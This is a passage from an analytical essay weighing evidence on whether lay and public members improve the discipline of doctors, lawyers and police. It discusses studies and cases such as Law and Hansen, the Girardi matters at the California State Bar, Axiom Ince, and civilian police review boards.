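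The share of public members had no statistically significant effect on total discipline or on any type of penalty. Law and Hansen conclude that public oversight does not appear to influence how often boards discipline doctors, but their numbers don't support a conclusion that strong. The 95% confidence interval for a ten-percentage-point increase in that share runs from about 0.6 fewer actions per 1,000 doctors to 1.6 more, or from an 8% fall to a 23% rise. At the top of that range, one extra public member on a board of ten would affect discipline about as much as independence from the state government.

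The estimate is imprecise partly because the boards differed little in their share of public members. None had a public majority in any of the four years, and on most the share was between 10% and 30%. If a board decides by simple majority, going from two public members in ten to three may never change a result. Law and Hansen believed that most boards require near-unanimity, which would give even a small minority some influence, but they had no data on voting rules.

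Disciplinary actions are also an imperfect measure of how well a board identifies bad doctors, because a board can raise its rate by punishing more good doctors as well as by catching more bad ones. The study would miss some of what public members achieve, such as the confidential letter in the Colorado miscarriage case.

An older study reached the opposite result. Dolan and Urban (1983), in *The determinants of the effectiveness of medical disciplinary boards*, found that in most years from 1960 to 1977, the main determinant of how actively a board disciplined doctors was its freedom from domination by doctors. But they also estimated that boards run entirely by non-physicians would still have acted very rarely.

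Law and Hansen point to differences in period and method. Boards in the 1960s disciplined only about 0.06% of doctors a year and faced little outside scrutiny, so public members may have had more to change. By the 1990s, malpractice suits, insurers and consumer groups were pressing doctors to police one another. The earlier study also measured discipline and lay participation differently, and it had no fixed effects, so lasting differences between states could have looked like the effect of public members. Law and Hansen say that their own data show a significant link for the mildest penalties when they leave out the board baselines. However, the larger of the two estimates they print is 1.87 with a standard error of 1.22, which is not significant, so the conflict between the two studies remains partly unexplained.

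Even a firm finding of no effect would not have shown that the boards were free of capture. Law and Hansen note that capture could appear in strict limits on who may enter the profession, such as a reluctance to recognise foreign qualifications, even while discipline appears sound.

### Ranking the boards

The consumer group Public Citizen regularly ranks boards by how often they take serious action, meaning action that clearly affects a doctor's ability to practise. Its *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, by Oshel and Steinbrook, uses actions recorded in the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal repository of reports on doctors, and averages three years to reduce the effect of chance. It leaves out probation because Oshel and Steinbrook consider most probation conditions unenforceable. Ohio came first of 54 boards with 1.82 serious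 actions a year per 1,000 doctors, and neighbouring Indiana came last with 0.17.

Chance cannot explain a gap that wide. At the national rate of 0.81, Indiana's 32,017 doctors would have faced about 78 serious actions over the three years, but the board took 16. Oshel and Steinbrook attribute the differences between states to the boards' performance because they see no reason to think doctors are worse in one state than in another. That is plausible for neighbouring states, but it doesn't show that Ohio's rate is the right one. Ohio's board could be catching more offenders, or treating as serious what other boards handle with a reprimand.

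The rankings also depend on whether boards report their actions fully and on time. Twenty-six of New York's actions from 2021 reached the data bank at least two months late. Pennsylvania's main board fell from 27th place to 52nd after its recorded serious actions dropped from 30 in 2021 to 13 in 2022 and none in 2023. Oshel and Steinbrook call the trend "particularly alarming", but the drop could also be due to the board failing to send in reports.

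Boards have objected to such rankings for years. According to MDedge, a medical news service, Public Citizen originally used data from the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards. The federation objected to how Public Citizen used the data, and some board executives apparently lost their jobs over the results. In 2012 the federation stopped reporting the states' actions. Its protest was self-interested, but if executives can lose their jobs over a ranking, boards have a reason to punish more doctors whether or not the evidence is good.

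Oshel and Steinbrook recommend appointing a substantial number of public members without conflicts of interest, but their ranking includes no data on who sits on each board, so it cannot be used to test whether that would help. They also found that hospitals had reported 933 doctors to the data bank as an immediate threat to health or safety, and that only 54.1% of those doctors had ever faced any action against their licence, even a reprimand. Hospital reviewers can recognise technical errors as well as visible misconduct, so this figure is closer to a hit rate than the raw rate is. It is still imperfect, since hospitals make mistakes and a board needs evidence that will stand up at a hearing.

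### What boards do about serious misconduct

Some of the boards' most criticised decisions required no medical knowledge. In July 2019 three members of Tennessee's board, two of them practising doctors, heard the case of Michael Lapaglia, a doctor who had pleaded guilty to federal drug and fraud charges. Allensworth and Gallagher report that Lapaglia had sold prescriptions for $300 in cash. He wrote them in another doctor's name because he had lost his own authority to prescribe controlled drugs after earlier discipline.

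The board reinstated Lapaglia's licence. The doctor who led the panel's deliberations was on his second day in the job, after a two-hour orientation, and said he had seen "someone who has a good heart". Nobody had told the panel that a federal appeals court had condemned a search in which Lapaglia paralysed a drug suspect to look for evidence inside his body. The misconduct was plain enough, but the panel lacked Lapaglia's full history and any guidance on penalties.

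Allensworth and Gallagher chose this case because the outcome was bad, so it can't show how common such outcomes are. Their figures from Tennessee are more informative. Between 2016 and 2020, the board found improper prescribing in 79 cases and let the doctor keep practising in 52 of them. It revoked the licence, temporarily or permanently, in only a third of cases involving sexual misconduct. The *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* found that, nationally, half of about 2,400 doctors disciplined for sexual misconduct were still practising.

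Leniency matters more when doctors offend repeatedly. DuBois and colleagues studied 280 cases of egregious wrongdoing by doctors and found that 97% involved repeated acts and at least a fifth involved an ignored report. Grant and Alfred found that doctors who returned to practice after a moderate or severe penalty were more than 20 times as likely to face discipline again as doctors with a clean record. Closer monitoring of doctors with a record probably explains some, but not all, of that difference.

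### Lay members in the United Kingdom

Britain has given lay people a much larger role. For most of its history, the General Medical Council was a body of doctors regulating other doctors. That ended after a series of scandals, above all the case of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered hundreds of patients. A public inquiry concluded that the Council had put fairness to doctors ahead of protecting patients wherever its procedures left room for discretion.

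Lay people now hold half the seats on the Council, and they also take part much earlier in a case. After an investigation, two case examiners decide whether to close it, issue a warning, agree restrictions with the doctor or send it to a hearing. Only one of the two may be a doctor, and both must agree. A separate tribunal service hears the serious cases, usually with a panel of one lawyer, one other lay member and one doctor. Panel members receive pay and several days of training, and must follow detailed published guidance on penalties.

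Allensworth and Gallagher compared 264 disciplinary cases in Tennessee with 218 tribunal cases decided in the UK in 2019 and 2020. They counted a penalty as severe if it stopped the doctor from practising, even temporarily. The UK tribunals imposed severe penalties in 88% of cases and Tennessee in 56%. For sexual misconduct, the figures were 95% and 67%. Tennessee's 67% includes suspensions and voluntary surrenders as well as revocations.

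These percentages overstate the difference, because British case examiners deal with many lesser cases before they reach a tribunal, while Tennessee's total includes cases that ended in a reprimand. By the researchers' figures, Tennessee also took serious action against a share of its doctors about two and a half times as large as Britain's. The researchers reply that Tennessee probably has more misconduct to punish, since American doctors can profit from selling prescriptions or performing unnecessary surgery. That may be right, but it contradicts Public Citizen's assumption that doctors behave much the same everywhere. Both critiques of American boards depend on a guess about how much misconduct there is.

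The comparison cannot isolate the effect of lay members either. Britain also brought in legally qualified chairs, pay, training, written guidance and a tribunal separate from the regulator, and any of these could have made the penalties harsher. The British system may allow a better test. One doctor whose case Allensworth and Gallagher follow appeared before six panels, three that included a single doctor and three that included two. If the tribunal service assigns panels without regard to the type of case, researchers could compare the decisions of the two kinds of panel while the rules, training and guidance stay the same. Allensworth and Gallagher do not report such a comparison. Law and Hansen come closest to isolating the lay effect, but none of the boards they studied had a lay majority.

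### California's attempt at a public majority

California came close to having a public majority on its medical board. The board has 15 members, seven of them public, according to the text of its 2023 renewal bill on CalMatters. According to a University of San Diego summary, state law also barred public members from forming a majority on the panels that discipline doctors, a rule that an earlier bill, AB 2060, would have changed. Clark (2021) reported for MedPage Today that the board faced a crisis of public confidence, and that all but a few of its members, including many of the doctors, wanted the public to hold most of the seats. Experts told Clark that no other state medical board had a public majority.

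The 2023 renewal bill, SB 815, would have added two public members, giving the public nine of the 17 seats. Legislators removed that provision on 12 July 2023, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (August 2023). Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that had pushed for the change, called its removal a loss for patients (*Bill To Strengthen Medical Board Oversight of Doctors Passes Final Assembly Policy*).

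The rest of the bill became law. It raised doctors' licence fees and created a unit to deal with complainants, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (November 2023). Once it has the staff, the board must also interview the complainant before closing a case about quality of care. These changes may do more to catch bad doctors than two extra votes would have. An official monitor had found that lack of money was holding back the board's investigations, and Law and Hansen's results weakly favour staff over public seats. An interview also lets a patient describe what the medical file leaves out before the board closes the case based on a doctor's reading of that file.

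In 2025, Allensworth and Gallagher reported that very few American medical boards had as many lay members as doctors. They propose moving discipline from the boards to a single tribunal in each state that would cover all the professions. Each panel would have a lawyer, a lay person and a member of the profession concerned. California's legislature must decide by 1 January 2028 whether to renew the state's medical board again.

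## Nonlawyers in the discipline of lawyers

There is little research on medical boards and almost none on the discipline of lawyers. In *Exploring Lawyer Misconduct*, Piquero, Meitl and colleagues (2016) found virtually no empirical work on how the profession punishes its members. No published study appears to measure whether nonlawyers change which offenders a disciplinary body catches. The evidence is mainly official inquiries into cases that went badly wrong and testimony from people who have worked in these systems.

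Piquero and colleagues examined 213 complaints that the Florida Bar resolved in 2001–02. Staff sent 119 to a grievance committee, which recommended a sanction in 70 of the 117 cases with complete records. The researchers chose about half of their sample from cases that had reached a committee, so these are not Florida's normal rates. They tested whether the outcome depended on the lawyer's sex, experience and professional position, and on whether a citizen or another legal professional had complained. They did not test whether it depended on who sat on the committee.

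The testimony is more encouraging. In The Practice's *Reimagining Attorney Discipline* (2026), Bruce Green, a law professor at Fordham, recalls a case in which every lawyer on a hearing panel found no misconduct and the one nonlawyer disagreed. The panel's chair helped the nonlawyer write a dissent, and an appellate court agreed with it. Green, who often sat on panels of three lawyers and one nonlawyer, doubts that lawyers are better than other people at deciding which witness to believe. His story shows that a lone nonlawyer can be right. Estimating how often would require counting the dissents that courts rejected and the cases in which a nonlawyer went along with a mistaken majority.

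### Minnesota's district committees

Minnesota appointed three lay members to its Lawyers Professional Responsibility Board in 1972, when only a handful of states let nonlawyers take part in discipline. According to the Office of Lawyers Professional Responsibility's *Nonlawyer Involvement in the Disciplinary System*, officials expected them to make the system more credible to complainants and the public. By 1978 a report for the board credited them with "insights and points of view that might otherwise be overlooked" by the lawyers. A review committee praised their contribution in 1993, and the state Supreme Court kept the arrangement in 2023 after an outside review. These are all officials' opinions of their own system, and they don't show how many cases came out differently because of the lay members.

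The board now has a chair, 13 lawyers and nine nonlawyers. Below it, 21 district committees investigate complaints and recommend what to do about them, under rules published by the Minnesota Legislature. A lay member of a district committee can therefore ask questions while the committee is still gathering facts, whereas public members of American medical boards usually get involved much later.

At least 20% of each district committee's members should be nonlawyers. In July 2024 the statewide figure was just under that, at 44 of 221. Nine of the 21 districts fell short, including three small ones with no nonlawyers. The office suggests that committee members recruit people they know and look in local bar associations, legal trade groups and Rotary clubs. Nonlawyers recruited through legal groups may understand legal practice better than most people, but may also be less willing to challenge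 it. One current public member of the state board works at a law school, according to the Lawyers Professional Responsibility Board.

### Who counts as a nonlawyer

Some countries choose outsiders with even closer ties to the law. Chan and Whalen-Bridge compare Japan and Singapore in *Who is Worthy?*, though confidentiality kept them from obtaining data on what nonlawyers achieve in either country. Japanese bar associations discipline practising lawyers (*bengoshi*) through committees that also include judges, prosecutors and "persons of learning and experience". The law does not define "persons of learning and experience", and the associations generally keep members' names confidential, but observers believe that most are academics, particularly law professors. Many of the committee members who are not *bengoshi* therefore have as much legal training as the lawyers they judge.

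A Japanese complainant whose case never gets past the local investigating committee can object to the national federation of bar associations, and then apply to a review board that must reflect public opinion. But the board can send the case back only if two-thirds of the members present agree. Singapore's statute uses the term "lay person", but Chan and Whalen-Bridge conclude that in practice this means an educated professional.

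According to the same article, reformers want nonlawyers involved to stop lawyers from whitewashing colleagues, to keep attention on the service clients receive, and to give the process moral authority. The usual objection is that people without legal training will defer to the lawyers. Law professors are less likely to defer on a point of law, but they are also less likely to know what it is like to be a client whose lawyer has stopped returning calls.

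Alaska's state tribunals for administrative disputes mix lay people with legal professionals. *The Role of Non-Lawyers on Administrative Tribunals* (Latta, 2014) reports the first survey of the lay members, which covered their training, their understanding of the duty to be impartial, and their relations with administrative law judges. Latta concludes that the lay members appear to take the work seriously, though lawyers sometimes doubt their competence. These tribunals do not discipline lawyers, and a survey of this kind can't measure the accuracy of their decisions, because members who overlooked a legal point would not know to report it.

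### Missing money and bad settlements

Lay members can judge many client complaints with little knowledge of law. If a lawyer has kept a client's money, missed a filing deadline or ignored letters for six months, the proof is in amounts and dates. A lawyer may have to explain which deadline applied, but after that a lay member only has to compare two dates. Poor strategy is harder to judge, because the lay member would need to know what a competent lawyer would have tried. Bad settlements are also hard to judge. Rosenthal needed five specialists to estimate what each injury claim was worth, and clients' ratings of their lawyers are no substitute for such estimates.

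Both kinds of question can arise in one case. Joe Ruigomez suffered burns over 80% of his body when a gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, in 2010. *The California State Bar*, a 2023 hearing paper by the California Assembly and Senate Committees on Judiciary, reports that the lawyer Thomas Girardi settled Ruigomez's claim for $53 million but told the family it had settled for just over $7 million. Judging whether $53 million was a good result required knowing the value of such claims, but anyone who had seen the settlement agreement could have recognised the lie.

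### Thomas Girardi and the State Bar of California

Thomas Girardi was one of the best-known plaintiffs' lawyers in the United States, and his suit over polluted water in Hinkley, California, inspired the film *Erin Brockovich*. The State Bar of California, which licenses and disciplines the state's lawyers, opened 205 matters about him over 40 years, according to its *Open Letter Regarding the State Bar's Thomas V. Girardi Disclosure* (2022). It opened 136 of them before December 2020, when a petition to force his firm into bankruptcy brought a rush of new complaints. About 120 of the matters concerned client trust accounts, the bank accounts in which lawyers must hold clients' money, and roughly half of those predated the petition. Girardi received no public discipline until the California Supreme Court disbarred him in June 2022.

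Three matters led to the disbarment, and the State Bar closed 64 others because of it. Another 13 ended in private measures such as warning letters. Of the remaining 125, staff closed 60 at intake, 61 after an investigation and four shortly before the charging stage.

The usual reason for closing a matter in the early years was insufficient evidence. It was the reason for closing all of the first 17 matters, opened between 1982 and 1987. One of those investigations lasted eight days. Staff closed a 1988 complaint because the client had not returned a form, and they closed two 1993 complaints about client money because client and lawyer had "resolved" the matter. A State Bar panel that heard complainants' appeals ordered at least two closed cases reopened. One then ended in a private measure, and staff closed the other again for lack of evidence.

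The State Bar later hired a law firm to find out whether Girardi's connections had protected him. Halpern May Ybarra Gelberg LLP's *Independent Investigation for the State Bar of California* (2023) describes a pattern in several of the cases about stolen money. Girardi receives a settlement and fails to pass on the client's share. The client asks for the money repeatedly and finally complains to the State Bar. Girardi then pays, the client withdraws the complaint, and the State Bar closes the case, often despite clear evidence of a violation.

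Closing the case made sense only if the dispute was between Girardi and that one client. A lawyer stealing from a trust account can pay the client who complains with money that belongs to clients who haven't complained yet. The California State Auditor's *The State Bar of California's Attorney Discipline Process* (2022) illustrates this with an invented lawyer and three clients. In the table, the shortfall is the amount owed to clients minus the balance in the account.

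| Event | Balance | Owed to clients | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| An $8,000 settlement arrives for client A | $8,000 | $8,000 | $0 |
| The lawyer takes $4,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| A $6,000 settlement arrives for client B | $10,000 | $14,000 | $4,000 |
| Client C pays $2,000 towards future expenses | $12,000 | $16,000 | $4,000 |
| The lawyer pays client A in full | $4,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 |
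| The lawyer takes another $4,000 | $0 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| The lawyer writes a $50 cheque for client C's costs | −$50 | $7,950 | $8,000 |

Client A no longer has anything to complain about, although the lawyer has already taken $4,000 and is about to take more. The first sign of trouble visible to outsiders is the bank's report of a $50 overdraft, and by then $8,000 is missing. Until 2022 the State Bar let staff close reports of overdrafts under $50 as trivial, sometimes without contacting the lawyer. Yet its own 2020 analysis had found that lawyers with smaller overdrafts were more likely to face discipline. Small overdrafts, especially repeated ones, tended to reflect more serious problems than large ones, which tended to be occasional bookkeeping mistakes.

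A bank statement shows only how much money is in the account. The amount owed to each client comes from the lawyer's ledgers, and California requires lawyers to reconcile the two every month. An investigator who obtained both could find any shortfall by subtraction, provided the ledgers were accurate. The California State Auditor describes a different lawyer who repeatedly failed to pay clients their settlements. The State Bar closed successive complaints when the clients withdrew them. When it finally examined the bank records, it found that the lawyer had taken nearly $41,000 from several clients.

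The official reports contain no such reconstruction of Girardi's accounts, and Halpern May Ybarra Gelberg LLP did not examine whether he had stolen from clients. But the hearing paper describes a case that a single record could have exposed. Girardi won a client named Josie Hernández a $135,000 settlement and apparently told her that the money had not arrived, while he was spending it. A bank statement showing the deposit would have revealed this. Tracing every client's money through a large firm's account would have been much harder. According to the State Bar of California's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023), Alyse Lazar, a lawyer who reviewed 115 of the closed files in 2021, found significant problems in how staff had investigated and evaluated such large, busy accounts. The State Bar was probably short of accounting skill rather than legal skill, since it had plenty of lawyers.

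Some State Bar staff also lacked independence. Girardi's firm paid more than $600,000 to one State Bar investigator, the investigator's wife and their business. Another investigator, whose daughter had worked at the firm, closed two complaints against Girardi for insufficient evidence. Halpern May Ybarra Gelberg LLP found that people with conflicts of interest had closed eight Girardi cases, about 6% of the matters opened before the bankruptcy petition. That count is a minimum, because many records had disappeared and some witnesses had died or refused to answer questions. Girardi also used his connections to discourage people from complaining. The known conflicts account for a small part of the failure, because staff without conflicts also closed cases against Girardi and other lawyers without looking at the money.

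Nonlawyers on the State Bar's governing board could do little about this. By 2022 they held six of the 13 seats, but the board sets strategy, and staff prosecutors decide which complaints to close. Even the staff had trouble seeing patterns, because the case system sorted allegations into 672 types, 46 of them about clients' money. A random audit in 2011–12 included one closed Girardi case, and the auditor, Lazar, urged the State Bar to reopen it.

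The reforms since then deal more directly with records than with who holds the seats. Staff can no longer close a case just because the client withdraws the complaint. They must investigate even a small overdraft if the lawyer has had another one, or a related complaint, in the previous two years. Since 2023, lawyers have also had to report their trust accounts to the State Bar every year.

### Lay majorities in England and Wales

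England and Wales gave nonlawyers much more power. The Legal Services Act 2007 created the Legal Services Board, which has a lay chair and a lay majority and oversees the regulators of each branch of the profession. Those regulators must also have lay majorities on their boards. One of them is the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors and their firms. The Act also set up a Legal Ombudsman, whose head must be a lay person, to handle complaints about poor service. Solicitors still hold most of the seats on the tribunal that decides misconduct charges against them. It had 32 solicitor members and 14 lay members when Chan and Whalen-Bridge wrote in 2018.

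In October 2023 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) closed Axiom Ince, a law firm that had grown quickly through mergers. The Law Society's *Independent review finds SRA handling of Axiom Ince inadequate and ineffective* reports that by then about £64 million was missing from the firm's client accounts, the English equivalent of trust accounts. About 1,400 people lost their jobs, and the Law Gazette reported that solicitors' contributions to a compensation fund would rise 270% to cover the loss.

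The SRA had visited the firm a year earlier, after Axiom reported concerns about a former employee in October 2022. Under SRA policy, forensic investigators should check a firm's accounts on every visit, whatever the reason for it. The Legal Services Board commissioned a review from Carson McDowell, a law firm in Northern Ireland, which found that the SRA "did not carry out an effective inspection of Axiom's client account". Legal Futures' *Axiom Ince report* also lists a recommendation that every law firm should again have to submit an accountant's report each year. The Legal Services Board's *Enforcement action begun against SRA following Axiom Ince review* gives the review's overall verdict that the SRA had not acted adequately, effectively or efficiently.

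On paper the SRA had what California lacked. Its board had a lay majority, and the published findings concern inadequate work, with no suggestion of gifts or favours. It also had forensic investigators and a policy of examining the accounts. It failed to use that access properly, and a lay board member would not normally see a firm's bank statements or know that an inspector had failed to check them properly. Two cases can't show whether lay majorities help on average, but they do show that regulators with very different boards can both miss huge thefts when nobody properly compares the money in the account with the money owed to clients.

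The SRA admitted some errors but disputed the review's findings, according to Legal Futures' *The SRA*. In May 2025 the Legal Services Board used its statutory powers to direct the SRA to make changes. The Berkeley Partnership, a consultancy that later reviewed the SRA's progress, wanted clear evidence that the reforms were improving results.

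## Civilian bodies that investigate or review the police

Public members of medical boards and lay members of lawyers' committees mostly judge cases that others have prepared. Some American cities employ civilians to collect the evidence in complaints about the police. According to the Scholars Strategy Network's *How Civilian Review Boards Can Further Police Accountability and Improve Community Relations*, nearly 150 civilian oversight bodies operate in the United States, mainly alongside large city forces. Investigative bodies look into complaints with their own non-police staff, who tend to have specialised training. Review boards, mostly made up of community volunteers, check the police's own investigations. Auditors look for patterns across many cases.

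### One complaint under each design

In a case that New York's Civilian Complaint Review Board (CCRB) closed in 2025, a police officer stopped a man driving a friend's car because its windows were too heavily tinted. The officer searched the front seats, the glove compartment and some bags in the back, found no weapons, arrested the man and took the car to the station. The man's complaint went to the CCRB, whose investigators are all civilians.

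The officer justified the search by saying that the driver and passenger had moved towards the back seat, that the passenger had previously been suspected of having a weapon, and that the driver was hostile. The investigators watched the body-camera footage and concluded that these reasons did not meet the legal threshold for a search without a warrant. The footage also showed that the officer had not asked who owned the car before seizing it. The board's members, who decide cases after staff investigate them, upheld the complaint, according to the CCRB's *Annual Report 2025*.

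Anyone could have watched that footage, but deciding whether the search was lawful took legal knowledge, because an unlawful search can look exactly like a lawful one. In another case from the same year, a moped rider complained about a traffic stop, and the board found the stop lawful because he had no helmet and had bought his licence plate from a local store. The CCRB says that many people do not know how much the law lets officers do. Its investigators are outsiders to the police, but they are no longer novices once they have learned the rules.

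Knowing the law does not help when the evidence is missing. A woman on an electric scooter reported that three officers in an unmarked car had pulled up beside her and asked what was in her bags. She had the car's licence plate number. The investigators identified the officers and confirmed that their car had been there for a few minutes. But the officers said they remembered nothing and the investigators found no video, so the board could not decide either way.

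In a city with a review board, the police department's own internal affairs unit would normally have investigated the window-tint complaint. The board's volunteers would then have read the finished file and said whether they agreed with the result. If the investigator had never asked about the car's owner, the file might have contained no sign that the seizure was improper. An alert reviewer could notice the gap and ask for more investigation, but would otherwise depend on the police's account, much as public members of medical boards depend on the reviewing doctor's.

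An auditor would probably not rule on the man's complaint. It would be one of hundreds in a sample, and the auditor might check whether the same officer kept making fruitless searches, since past complaints help to predict later lawsuits, or whether the department kept closing such complaints for bad reasons, as happened in Chicago. Investigators there could seek an override of the sworn-affidavit rule if they had other evidence. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Affidavit Override in Disciplinary Investigations* (2020) found that both the police department and the city's civilian investigative agency had failed to seek overrides even when supporting evidence was available. Somebody reviewing a single closed file could easily have accepted the missing affidavit as a good reason for closing it. The Office also recommended steps to stop investigators from discouraging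 people from signing affidavits.

Auditors need records with accurate labels. In an unfinished draft, *Management of Police Misconduct Investigations*, Ba, Kaplan and colleagues (2023) describe reading more than 9,000 non-public accounts of investigations in Philadelphia. Of the complaints that the city's public data classed as "departmental violations", 36% concerned serious matters such as improper searches and arrests, theft or mishandled evidence. An auditor who counted the labels without reading the files would have missed these serious complaints.

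### What powers the boards have

The same draft lists the powers of civilian bodies at the 100 largest American police agencies, which employ more than a third of the country's local police officers.

| What a civilian body could do | Agencies, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Take some part in handling complaints | 69 |
| Receive complaints from the public | 59 |
| Investigate independently | 46 |
| Issue subpoenas | 42 |
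| Recommend discipline | 40 |
| Impose discipline | 5 |

A subpoena is a legal order to hand over evidence or testify, and a board that cannot issue one may have to rely on whatever the police choose to provide. The five bodies that could impose discipline oversaw the police in Rochester, Cleveland, Milwaukee, Detroit and St Louis County. Most smaller departments have no civilian body. *The Democratic Deficit in American Policing* (Krishnamurthy, 2023) cites a federal estimate that fewer than 12% of police departments had an oversight board in 2016.

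Some boards have done little work. St Louis set one up after an officer killed Michael Brown in nearby Ferguson in 2014. According to Krishnamurthy, the city's police later shot 53 people over roughly six years, killing 27, and the board reviewed none of those cases. Houston's board consists of unpaid volunteers who are not allowed to announce their findings publicly. State legislatures can also take away boards' powers. Florida has barred civilian bodies from investigating police misconduct or overseeing departments' own investigations, and Tallahassee's board then shut down, Governing reported.

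### Whether boards lead to more findings against officers

If civilian boards catch misconduct that the police would overlook, cities with boards might uphold more complaints than cities without them. Two studies have made this comparison, and their results conflict.

Hickman's *Citizen Complaints about Police Use of Force* (2006) used a federal survey of 496 city police departments with at least 100 officers. In 2002, departments with a civilian board sustained (upheld) 6% of complaints about force, compared with 11% in departments without one. But the departments with boards also received more complaints, 11.9 per 100 officers compared with 6.6. Multiplying each complaint rate by the share sustained gives about 0.7 sustained complaints per 100 officers in both groups (11.9 × 6% = 0.71 and 6.6 × 11% = 0.73).

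The lower percentage therefore came from the extra complaints, and Hickman's data cannot show whether those were weak complaints that people filed because a board made it easier or good ones that the departments wrongly rejected. The departments with boards were also much bigger, with an average of about 1,300 officers against 270 in those without, judging by their complaint figures. City departments with 1,000 or more officers sustained 6% of complaints, compared with 9% to 15% in the smaller size groups, so the lower percentage may simply be typical of big-city policing. Only about a quarter of the boards could investigate independently and issue subpoenas, so the comparison provides little evidence about boards with those powers.

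Terrill and Ingram (2015), in *Citizen Complaints Against the Police*, found the opposite. They collected two years of complaints from each of eight cities between 2004 and 2008 and counted each allegation against each officer separately.

| City | Who handled complaints | Allegations investigated | Share sustained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Wayne | Internal affairs | 92 | 9.8% |
| Columbus | Internal affairs | 1,875 | 11.9% |
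| Colorado Springs | Internal affairs or the officer's commanders | 813 | 10.0% |
| St Petersburg | Internal affairs or commanders, with civilian review | 245 | 29.4% |
| Knoxville | Internal affairs or commanders, with civilian review | 146 | 14.4% |
| Charlotte-Mecklenburg | Internal affairs or commanders, with civilian review | 378 | 13.2% |
| Portland | Internal affairs or commanders, with an independent intake office | 1,285 | 2.2% |
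| Albuquerque | Internal affairs or independent investigators | 729 | 16.5% |

Adjusted for the type of allegation, the odds that an allegation would be sustained were 78% higher in the three cities with civilian review than in the two that relied on internal affairs alone. At that rate, a department that sustained 12% of allegations would instead sustain about 20%. Terrill and Ingram suggest that police investigators are more careful when they know outsiders will check their decisions. Albuquerque's independent office investigated most allegations itself, including the serious ones, but the city's results did not differ significantly from those of the internal affairs cities. In Portland the odds were 80% lower, although many of its cases had no outcome yet.

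The study also compared different investigators within the police. Allegations that went to an officer's own commanders had 39% lower odds of being sustained than those that went to internal affairs. The commanders may have been too close to the officers to judge them impartially, but Terrill and Ingram concede that they may also have understood the evidence better and rightly cleared more people. The sustained rate doesn't show which explanation is right. Black officers in the study had about 75% more allegations sustained than white officers, while allegations from Black complainants were less likely to be sustained. Bias could explain both results, but so could differences between the cases, and the sustained rate can't distinguish between them.

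The 78% figure is less reliable than the sample of more than 5,000 allegations makes it look. Civilian review varied only between cities, so the comparison is between three cities with civilian review and two with internal affairs review, and any other difference between the two groups could explain the result. The share of allegations sustained ranged from 13% to 29% among the three civilian review cities. That gap is wider than the one between the two designs, which sustained 19% and 12% overall.

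The number of complaints differed greatly here too, but in the other direction. Charlotte-Mecklenburg served the largest population of the eight but investigated only 378 allegations, a fifth of the number in Columbus. If only the strongest complaints were investigated in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, its police would have sustained a larger share even without civilian review. Fort Wayne counts against this explanation, because its patrol officers also attracted few allegations but its sustained rate was ordinary. However, Fort Wayne contributed only 92 cases.

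### Why the two studies can disagree

The sustained rate depends on the mix of complaints as well as on the investigators' skill. Suppose investigators in every city sustain 60% of the complaints that involve real misconduct and 5% of those that don't. If 20% of a city's complaints involve real misconduct, its investigators will sustain 16% of all complaints. If a new board makes complaining easier and the proportion falls to 10%, they will sustain 10.5%. If people complain only when they have a very strong case and the proportion is 30%, investigators will sustain 21.5%. A study that compared these cities would find large differences in sustained rates even though the investigators were equally skilled.

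Selection can also affect who investigates, because cities do not adopt boards at random. Krishnamurthy cites a survey of 97 civilian bodies, nearly 80% of which began in response to excessive force or racially biased policing. A police department with that history may be unwilling to find against its officers, and the low share of complaints it sustains would then make the board look useless or harmful. A city may also adopt civilian review because its mayor and police chief already take complaints seriously, and the board would then get credit for the results of their attitude.

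Comparing the same cities before and after they introduced a board would remove some of these differences, if the researcher also had an independent measure of how many complaints were justified. Neither study had such a measure, so neither can show whether civilian boards raise the hit rate or the false-alarm rate.

### When chance chooses the investigator

Jordan and Kim (2025), in *Strengthening police oversight*, avoid the problem of comparing cities by studying only Chicago, where complaints went to supervising investigators almost at random. Some supervisors were more inclined than others to obtain the sworn affidavits that complaints needed, and so opened more investigations. Because assignment was nearly random, the officers whose complaints went to these supervisors should have been similar, on average, to the other officers who faced complaints. Any later difference between the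 two groups probably came from the supervisors.

Officers with a persistent supervisor received fewer new complaints during the first three months of the investigation. Before a scandal hit the city, they also made more arrests than other officers, which suggests that they did not reduce complaints simply by avoiding the public. After the scandal, the effect on arrests reversed. Jordan and Kim conclude that investigators can improve officers' behaviour in ordinary times but may have the opposite effect when oversight is already intense.

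This is better evidence of cause and effect than either comparison of cities, but it shows that officers react to being investigated, not that the investigators reached the right verdicts. The fall in complaints also covers only three months, and complaints exclude misconduct that victims do not report.

### Whether boards change police behaviour

Krishnamurthy looked for longer-lasting effects in 242 cities with more than 100,000 people, using data from 1980 to 2020. Krishnamurthy matched each city that created a civilian board with similar cities that had none, and compared how policing changed in the two groups over the next five years. Law and Hansen used a similar method to study medical boards.

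The study found no detectable reduction in killings by police, in arrests for minor offences such as disorderly conduct, or in Black residents' exposure to either. It also found no detectable change in the share of murders that the police solved. Krishnamurthy included this measure to check whether officers were doing less work, which would lead to fewer arrests but also fewer solved murders.

Police killings are rare in any one city, so the study could have missed a modest reduction. Krishnamurthy attributes the result to the boards' weakness, since 89.5% of them could not discipline officers. That is plausible, but the study does not test it by comparing weak boards with strong ones. The data record each board's powers only when it began, and those powers often changed later. Mikdash (2023) provides some evidence against the explanation. It studied investigations by the police themselves,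 who can punish officers, and found no effect on officers' use of force even when the penalty was a suspension. Giving a civilian board the same power might therefore achieve less than reformers hope.

Giving a board more power could also persuade victims that complaining is worth the effort. In a 2002 survey that Hickman cites, 75% of people who had experienced police force thought it was excessive, but only about 10% complained to the police department and about 1% to a civilian board. Krishnamurthy showed each of 1,537 Chicago residents one of four proposals for a new board, chosen at random. People were more willing to report misconduct and attend meetings when the proposed board had strong disciplinary powers and elected members, and the effect was greatest in heavily policed neighbourhoods. Stating these intentions in a survey takes much less effort than acting on them. If people did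 act on them, a stronger board would hear about more misconduct, but the share of complaints it sustained might fall at the same time.

### Money and backlogs

A board with the right to investigate still needs staff to carry out investigations. The country's first formal civilian review board, in Washington, D.C., began in 1948. In its first 16 years it reviewed 54 cases and sent eight back to the police chief for action. It closed in 1995 with a backlog it could not manage.

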